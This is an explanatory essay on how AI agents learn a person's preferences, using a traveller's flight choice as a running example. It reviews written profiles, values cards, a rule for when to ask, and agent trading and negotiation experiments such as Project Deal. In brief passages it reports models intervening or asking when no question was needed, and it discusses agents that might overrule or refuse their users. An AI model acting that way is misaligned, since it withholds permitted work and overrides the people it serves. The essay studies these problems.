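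As the second row shows, people's confirm-or-remove edits made the film predictions no better. Yet people clearly preferred the summaries that included those edits, by a margin more than twice as large for films as for moral dilemmas, although the summaries used slightly different settings from the accuracy figures. So if the traveller reads her profile and says "yes, that's me", the agent learns that she likes the description, but it has to predict some of her choices to find out whether the description is accurate.

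### Exceptions, defaults and different kinds of truth

A written preference can preserve distinctions that a single numerical weight averages out. Suppose a traveller took a window seat on eight flights and asked for an aisle seat on two. A model with one weight for seats would represent this as a moderate preference for windows, and an agent using it might book an aisle seat to save $5. The sentence "Window seat unless I ask for an aisle" records both the default and the condition for overriding it.

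People qualify their preferences when they can write them out. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 written descriptions of how an AI model should behave, from people in 75 countries. One person wanted an AI that "should never sound human, unless otherwise asked". The survey had invited people to mention different contexts, so its results can't show how often they would mention them unprompted.

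Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%. But people meant different things by it. Some wanted the AI to present all sides and let them decide, while others wanted reliable sources or expert consensus. A smaller group appealed to scientific methods such as peer review. Many wanted the AI to admit when it was unsure, and some wanted the truth even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect.

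Suppose the traveller asks whether 50 minutes is enough to change planes. Depending on what she means by a truthful answer, the agent might give the airport's official minimum, add passengers' complaints that the minimum is unrealistic, or admit that it doesn't know how often people miss the connection.

A rating scale would hide all this. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, 1,396 of the same people rated the importance of factual, informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average, which looks like a consensus. *PRISM-X* also puts preferences for factual truth, for not lying and for admitting uncertainty into separate groups.

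Written preferences can still lack detail. Most people who asked for truthfulness used only a word like "factual" or "accurate", and the descriptions averaged 40 words. The agent would have to ask these people what they meant.

### The same words, another reader

Readers can interpret even a detailed text differently. When two researchers independently sorted a tenth of the descriptions into categories, their agreement score was 0.49, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model and a researcher scored 0.55 on the same sample. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale attribute much of the human disagreement to different understandings of the categories, so the descriptions may be clearer than these scores suggest.

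The risk to the traveller is greatest where text replaces a number. If her profile contains only "I'll pay a reasonable amount to save time", one model might interpret that as $50 an hour and book flight A, while its successor might interpret it as $80 and book flight B. Her record has not changed, and she has no reason to check it. A small case of this occurred in the experiments with GATE, when GPT-4o treated an answer as a ban although GPT-4 had not. Writing "$80 an hour" in the profile solves the problem for this sentence, provided a program does the arithmetic.

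Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, argue more broadly against storing values as unstructured text. For example, if a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam, the instruction "be helpful" doesn't settle whether the AI should supply them, refuse so that the student learns, or explain the ideas without giving answers. Adding "but be safe" after something goes wrong may also change how the AI applies its other instructions, in ways that are hard to predict. Such text also includes things that aren't values, such as political slogans and suggestions from the AI that a user merely accepted.

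They argue this without an experiment to measure how often it happens, and their main targets are the principles that companies write for everyone. A personal profile is easier to check because its author is available. The agent could store a dozen of the traveller's actual decisions with the text and test whether any new model can predict them before letting it spend her money. CLIPR's written rules often worked with a different language model, so many profiles would probably pass this test.

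### Why she prefers it

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences are useful evidence of what people care about, but object to treating them as fundamental. They use the term *preferentism* for the assumptions that preferences adequately represent human values, that being rational means satisfying preferences as well as possible, and that an AI system should therefore aim to satisfy them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, found that most leave values undefined and use preferences as a stand-in. This suggests that researchers do hold the view being criticized, though the review builds on Zhi-Xuan's critique and so isn't independent support for it.

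Their main complaint is that a preference is *thin*, meaning that "B over A" doesn't include why B is better. Concepts like health, beauty or honesty are *thick* because they both describe and evaluate. On their account, people first judge the options by several such values, then weigh the values against each other as far as they can, and then choose. A preference is the result, and an agent that stores only the result may have no basis for choosing when the options change.

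Suppose the airline adds a flight that costs $1,200 and takes 36 hours, including a free night in a hotel. At $80 an hour, its total cost is $4,080, $940 more than B's. The hotel may still make it the best flight on offer if the traveller pays to save time because she wants to be rested for her meeting, but it is probably the worst if she wants to get home to her children. Her choices among A, B and C fit both reasons. The agent could add hours of sleep as another attribute, but it can't tell which attribute to add without knowing her reason.

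Edelman and colleagues add that choices reflect values along with everything else that affects behaviour. Someone may put a career ahead of relationships out of ambition or because of pressure from others, and the choice looks the same either way.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an assistant should follow the norms of its role. A good assistant doesn't assume it knows what a person wants. When her options are hard to compare, it helps her understand them instead of pretending that one is best. It lets her values change without manipulating them, and it takes other people into account.

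The last of these can conflict with her preferences. Suppose the traveller asks the agent to reserve the seats on either side of hers under false names, then cancel just before departure so that they stay empty. Her preference is clear, but a good travel agent would refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that the people affected should agree on such norms. Where people's values conflict, they favour bargaining and mutual agreement over adding up everyone's preferences, and they suggest that some groups might get a veto. For example, copyright holders could stop an AI from copying their work even if most users wanted it to.

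### Asking for values instead of choices

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, developed a way to collect values directly. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define a value as a criterion that someone uses to make choices and that isn't merely a means to something else. For example, someone picking a restaurant to catch up with an old friend may want a place quiet enough for a real conversation, which is a value, and also needs it to be open, which isn't.

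Their method starts with GPT-4 interviewing a person. If the person offers a slogan or a rule, GPT-4 asks what good the rule protects, or about a time when they lived by it and what they paid attention to then. It puts the answers on a *values card*, which has a title and a short list of things to attend to, and the person can edit the card. "Honesty" can lead to quite different cards, such as one about matching claims to the evidence, one about noticing how one's words could be misunderstood, and one about speaking in a way that feels true to oneself.

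The cards then become points in a *moral graph*. GPT-4 writes a story about someone who moves from one value to another in a particular situation, and participants say whether that person became wiser. If most participants agree that the person did, the researchers add an arrow from the old value to the new one. One value counts as wiser than another if a person who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because it clarifies what mattered about the old value or balances it against something else. The researchers find the wisest values for a situation with PageRank, a method designed for ranking web pages. A value ranks higher if the values it improves on also rank highly.

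Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, including what an AI should tell a Christian girl who is considering an abortion. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and together they produced 85 distinct values and 100 arrows, with only one small cycle. Each participant saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% thought their value's position was fair. On the abortion question, women with relevant experience mentioned "Informed Autonomy" most often. That value rose in the ranking as more people took part, although nobody had marked those women as experts.

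The stories are the weakest part of the method. GPT-4 wrote them to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, so participants' agreement may partly reflect how persuasive the stories were. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk. Showing other participants a story in which the person moves the opposite way would help measure it. The researchers also hadn't yet trained a model on the graph, so the study can't show whether people would prefer the resulting AI.

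They designed the graph to combine many people's values, but a travel agent could use the same interview with one traveller. It might ask her about a trip that went well and what she paid attention to when planning it. The idea of a wiser value also bears on which of her tastes should count when they change. If she used to buy the cheapest ticket and now chooses flights that let her sleep, the agent can ask whether she learned something or just got used to comfort. However, if the agent supplies the explanation for her, it could present almost any upgrade to business class as a sign that she has become wiser.

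### In defence of preferences

An agent couldn't tell from a values card whether to book A or B. A low fare is usually a means to something else, so by this definition it isn't a value and wouldn't appear on a card. Yet the traveller has to pay more to sleep. If she buys A instead of B, she accepts seven more hours of travel to save $400, whatever her reasons. She still has to trade off values that conflict, and her preference records how she did it.

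Her choices can also prove the record wrong. If the agent predicts B and she picks A, anyone can see the mistake. People can judge a values card only by whether it feels right, and the film experiment shows that this feeling can be a poor measure of accuracy.

Another question is whose judgment counts. A traveller who spends 33 hours on flight D instead of 23 on B saves $700. If she wants the money for concert tickets, she doesn't have to convince her agent that concerts are part of living well. An agent that looks for the real values behind her preferences may start overruling her, and one that follows role norms will sometimes refuse her because of standards that other people set. Edelman and colleagues would answer that treating every choice as her own judgment also means accepting the choices she made under pressure or out of addiction, and that deciding which choices to exclude requires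 some theory of what is good for people. This problem is serious for an app that learns from compulsive scrolling but smaller for flights, where the agent can ask her which past bookings she regrets.

The two sides disagree less about travel than this suggests. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that a single scale can be reasonable for narrow tasks where people are willing to make trade-offs, such as travel planning, and that an assistant built around role norms still has to learn each user's preferences. They object mainly to an assistant that uses those numbers in the rest of her life. At $80 an hour, a three-hour dinner with her father costs $240 in time, and an agent that knew nothing else about her might decline the invitation.

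## Deciding and negotiating with an incomplete preference record

An agent that knows only the $80 figure could avoid turning down dinner with the traveller's father by asking her about it. But it can't check every decision with her, or she might as well make them all herself. A rule for when to ask follows from the value of information:

1. Act if no plausible answer would change the choice.
2. Ask if the expected improvement is worth more than the trouble of answering.
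3. Otherwise take a step she can undo, or hand the choice back to her.

When the user's price weight was equally likely to be 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8, asking her to choose between A and B raised expected utility by 0.06, while the annoyance of being asked lowered it by 0.02. The agent should therefore ask her instead of booking B, its best guess.

The question's value of 0.06 assumes that she can't exchange the ticket. Suppose she can exchange it for free and would notice a wrong booking in time with probability q. She would then fix that share of the mistakes even if the agent didn't ask, so the question is worth only 0.06 × (1 − q). At q = 0.75 that is 0.015, which is too little to justify asking, so the agent should book B and send her the itinerary.

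A q of 0.75 may be optimistic, since people in the experiment by Zheng and colleagues caught only 23% to 37% of the errors after answering the assistant's questions. At those rates the question is worth only about 0.04, even with nothing subtracted for the exchange, but the agent should still ask.

A nonrefundable fare also makes other questions worth asking. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the date of the traveller's meeting isn't settled, and a 50% chance that an unsettled meeting will move, making her $1,300 ticket worthless. Her expected loss is 5% of $1,300, or $65, so a flexible fare that costs $100 more is not worth buying without asking her first. But if the agent asks "Is the date fixed?", it needs the flexible fare only if she says no, at an expected cost of $10. Asking therefore saves her an expected $55, more than the $37 the agent could gain by finding out whether she had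 seen flight B.

If she is asleep and the fare is about to rise, the agent can look for a step she can undo, such as a 24-hour hold. Handing the choice back means showing her A and B in full and letting her pick. This takes more of her time than a single question. It suits a traveller who has no settled view of what an hour is worth, since another question about it might only make her construct one. When little is at stake, the agent can simply book its best guess. (How much people should delegate and how much they actually do are separate questions, as *Choose Your Agent* (2026) points out.)

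### Recognising when a question is unnecessary

*Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns the first part of the rule into an exact test. For each set of preferences p that a person might have, let Γ(p) be the options acceptable under p. The agent should *act* if at least one option belongs to Γ(p) for every possible p. If each p has acceptable options but no option is acceptable under every p, the agent should *ask*. If no option meets the person's requirements, learning more about her preferences can't help, so the agent should *relax* the request by proposing the smallest permitted change to it.

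| What the agent knows | What it should do |
|---|---|
| Her price weight is 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6 | Act, because B is best for all three |
| Her price weight is 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8 | Ask, because each weight makes a different flight best |
| She wants to pay at most $1,000 and travel for at most 25 hours | Relax, because no flight qualifies, for example by suggesting a limit of $1,300 |

Unlike the value of information, this test doesn't account for probabilities or stakes. If her price weight is either 0.63 or 0.65, the test requires the agent to ask her a question, even though the wrong flight would leave her worse off by at most 0.015.

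The researchers built 4,320 puzzles about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing an apartment for a group, and stable matching, which pairs people up according to their rankings of each other. The puzzles came in pairs that shared the same kind of gap or constraint, but only one puzzle in each pair called for intervention. For example, a puzzle might leave out which of two apartments someone ranks higher. The model should ask for that ranking when it determines the group's choice, and act without asking when the same apartment wins either way.

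GPT-6 Astra made the right decision 92.6% of the time, and was right on both versions of a puzzle 85.6% of the time. Nearly all its errors were on puzzles where it should have acted. It got 303 of those 2,160 puzzles wrong (14%), compared with 18 of the 2,160 where it should have asked or relaxed a requirement. Claude Sonnet 5 made 551 errors, 468 of them on puzzles where it should have acted. Gemini 3.1 Pro often intervened because the group's objective was unclear, even when one choice was acceptable under every objective on the list.

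GPT-6 Astra correctly chose to relax a requirement in all 720 puzzles that called for it, but every one of those responses failed a stricter check of its content because it left out a field that the prompt hadn't clearly asked for. The model's 50.8% pass rate on that check is therefore misleading.

The prompt also affected the decisions themselves. On a separate set of 540 pairs, spelling out what a response had to contain raised the share of pairs where GPT-6 Astra got both versions right from 76.7% to 98.3%. Some of the unnecessary asking therefore probably comes from how developers request the answer, which they can fix without retraining the model. In a follow-up with 540 puzzles that required a question or a changed requirement, GPT-6 Astra completed 99.1% correctly after receiving a reply.

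In Visa's shopping test, models made something closer to the opposite error, buying before they had uncovered all of the customer's requirements. The results probably differ because Li and colleagues gave the models everything they needed to work out which possibilities were still open. A shopping agent has to realise for itself that something is missing, as does an agent told only to find "the cheapest flight".

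### Agents trading people's belongings

In December 2025, Anthropic's *Project Deal* tested a market in which agents could not consult anyone once trading began. Anthropic gave 69 employees a budget of $100 each. Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should negotiate. Anthropic used the answers to write instructions for each person's agent. The agents then posted listings, haggled and closed deals on Slack. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items, and the employees met to exchange the goods. Afterwards, 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

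One agent bought a man the same model of snowboard he already owned. The choice matched his taste, but a second one was worth much less to him, and the short interview had apparently not covered what he owned. Under the rule above, the agent should have asked, since the answer would have changed the decision and taken him a few seconds to give. Anthropic itself says that real agents shouldn't work without any human sign-off. In a negotiation, the equivalent of a refundable ticket is a deal that takes effect only once the principal approves it, although a seller with other buyers may not be willing to wait.

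Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel with the same people and used one run for the real exchange. In two runs, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each participant had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a weaker model.

| Outcome | Effect of having Opus instead of Haiku |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | 2.07 more |
| Price when selling the same item | $2.68 higher |
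| Price when buying the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with a deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.22 higher, not statistically significant |

The median price was $12, so a difference of two or three dollars is large. The same buyer paid the same seller $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus handled the sale and $38 when Haiku did.

People with the weaker agent didn't seem to notice. Like everyone else, they rated their deals about 4 on a seven-point scale, where 4 meant fair to both sides and either end meant unfair to one side. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results they got with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku.

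This is weaker evidence than it sounds. With 28 people, the difference would have been statistically significant only if at least 20 preferred the Opus results, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate preference. Deals that were unfair in opposite directions would also average out to 4 on the fairness scale. But the participants saw the results of all four runs before they answered. A real customer would see only her own agent's deals, so she would have even less chance of noticing that a better agent could have got more.

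### Ranking ten books after a five-minute chat

The agent that bought the snowboard traded competently but lacked a fact about the man it was buying for. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) found that missing information about the person was also the main problem in a second, more controlled market. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, spent about five minutes telling Claude what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy.

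The participants also ranked ten books, and the agent's rankings agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs. That is about 27 of the 45 pairs on average, compared with 22 or 23 for a random order. Anthropic considers this surprisingly good for such a short chat. Some disagreement is unavoidable, because people don't always rank the same books in the same order twice. But a ranking by general popularity would probably beat a random order too, so the chats may not account for all 11 points above chance. This measure also gives the same weight to swapping someone's two favourites as to ranking a book she would never open above a favourite.

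The agents traded well on the information they had. The market fell short of the best possible result mostly because they knew too little about their participants, and better bargaining can't make up for that. Suppose the traveller's agent is negotiating for a room near her meeting, and a more distant hotel costs $150. She would pay $60 extra to be near the meeting if she had no car, but only $15 extra if she had one, so the agent should pay at most $210 in the first case and $165 in the second. The agent assumes she has no car and bargains the nearby hotel down from $220 to $180, the lowest price it will accept. According to the agent's record, she is $30 better off than she would be at the distant hotel, but if she has rented a car, she is actually $15 worse off.

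Anthropic also re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The model affected how well an agent negotiated more than the instructions did, as in *Project Deal*.

### When instructions make a difference

Participants in *Project Deal* could tell Claude how they wanted their agent to behave. One wanted to be thought of as nice, while another asked Claude to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether an item sold or on what buyers paid. Sellers who gave aggressive instructions got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of that came from the higher asking prices they had given in their interviews.

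In *Agentic Interactions* (2026), Imas, Lee and Misra found that the person behind an agent matters a great deal. Participants wrote instructions for agents that would negotiate over a used Toyota Camry. The seller could get $18,000 elsewhere and the buyer could pay $22,000 elsewhere, so a deal created $4,000 for the two to divide. Each of them wrote one prompt for the buyer and one for the seller, could test the prompts in as many simulated negotiations as they liked, and earned a bonus based on their average gain in the two roles. Other participants negotiated the same deal directly with each other.

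Imas and colleagues found that the results of negotiations between agents varied at least as much as those between humans, and if anything more, even though agents don't get tired or angry. The text of the prompts explained about 63% of the variation, and the prompt writers' personal characteristics about 17%. The writers' gender and personality helped predict how well the agents did, although the agents had no information about who had written their prompts. Imas and colleagues call the ability to instruct an agent well "machine fluency", and suggest that it could become a new source of inequality. They also report that better models made little difference.

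This seems to contradict Anthropic's results because the two experiments studied different kinds of instructions. Anthropic tested the effect of one feature, how aggressive the agent was asked to be. The participants in *Agentic Interactions* wrote a whole strategy, which could include the first offer, the size of each concession and when to walk away. Asking prices are also instructions, and they did affect what items sold for in *Project Deal*.

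The studies also differed in who wrote the agents' instructions. In *Project Deal*, Claude questioned everyone in the same way before Anthropic set the instructions, so people's skill at writing them probably mattered less. Ellis and Huang found a similar benefit when Claude wrote instructions from people's choices. The people who negotiated over the Camry had to write their own.

The two experiments also measured different things. Anthropic compared the averages of two groups, which can be equal even when individual instructions have large effects that cancel out. It estimated that aggressive instructions raised the chance of selling an item by 5 percentage points, but the margin of error was roughly 13 points, so a useful effect is still possible. For its model comparison, Anthropic used its best model at the time and its smallest. A negotiation over one price may also give a stronger model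 fewer chances to show its advantage than a market with hundreds of items.

Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate supply contracts in 9,840 simulations, and varied what they told each agent about how costly delay was for each side. This instruction accounted for 90% of the variation in how buyer and seller divided the gains, counting only variation from factors in the experiment's design. More capable models mainly increased the total gains and avoided bad deals. The weakest group of models accepted contracts that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations, compared with 0.6% for the middle group and none for the strongest.

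A firm can make its agent more or less patient than the firm itself is, so the agent's patience setting is partly a bargaining tactic. Both agents in these simulations knew each other's patience, but a real hotel's agent would have to guess the traveller's, so the effect could be smaller.

An agent's tone can affect how well it does in some negotiations. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) held a competition with more than 120,000 negotiations between agents whose prompts the participants had designed. Cold or ruthless agents tended to do worse, according to MIT Sloan, although many participants had expected a ruthless agent to do best.

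Together, the experiments suggest that instructions help most when they give the agent a limit or strategy it would otherwise lack. An instruction such as "Be tough" gives the agent no information about a traveller's preferences. Before negotiating for a hotel room, it should therefore ask the traveller what she would do without a deal, how long she can wait, and whether she has a car.

### Measuring how well an agent represents someone

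Researchers have judged agents by whether they agree with their principals' choices, how satisfied the principals are, and how much money the agents gain. An agent can do well on all three measures and still make a wrong decision, such as buying the wrong ticket.

The careless traveller buys flight A because she underestimates how much time flight B saves. If an agent books A for her, she will probably be satisfied, because it is the flight she would have picked and it costs $400 less than B. An agent that booked B would leave her $160 better off, but it would go against her choice, spend more of her money and perhaps annoy her.

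Agreement with later choices is the easiest of the three to test, because the agent makes a prediction and the person then confirms or refutes it. But it rewards an agent for repeating her mistakes, and it requires her to have a preference. It also depends on which choices the researchers test. If they had asked the man with two snowboards which model he liked best, his agent would have scored full marks. Weighting each error by how much worse off it leaves her would help with some of these problems. For a traveller who values an hour at $80, booking C instead of B is more than twice as bad as booking A instead of B, but a simple percentage counts the two errors equally.

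Satisfaction covers things nobody thought to put in the record, such as whether the agent was pleasant to deal with. But people judge what they got without knowing what they could have had, as *Project Deal* suggests. They may also be satisfied because the agent changed what they wanted, as the chatbot that promoted sponsored books may have done.

Money works well as a measure in the used-car experiment because the researchers gave everyone the same goal, to gain as much as possible. The experiment therefore tests how well people can instruct an agent to pursue a known goal, but leaves out the problem of finding out what they want. In *Project Deal*, people had goals of their own. The participant who wanted to seem nice might have been glad to lose a few dollars. Another told her agent that it could buy a present for itself for under $5, and it offered $3 for 19 ping-pong balls. The agent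 did what she had asked, even though the purchase was a loss when measured by money gained.

Negotiators can also achieve similar gains by behaving very differently. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three, then had language models from 2024 play the same games among themselves. In the version with three colours, the people achieved 59% of the highest possible gains and GPT-4o achieved 62%. People proposed fair-looking trades that others often rejected, while GPT-4o made cautious offers that left a lot for the other side and that the other copies usually accepted. Someone who had the model bargain for her might get a typical result in a way she would never have chosen, and she could do worse against a less generous opponent.

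A more direct test is to ask a person whether she would swap what she has for a realistic alternative. *Project Deal* came close when it asked people to rank what they had bought and sold in the four runs. A travel company could do the same for a random sample of bookings that customers can still change: "You have flight A. Flight B costs $400 more and arrives seven hours sooner. Would you like to switch?" Because the offer states the time saved, it would reveal the careless traveller's mistake, which the other measures miss. The offer could influence the customer's choice, so the company would need to vary the wording and sometimes offer A to customers who hold B.
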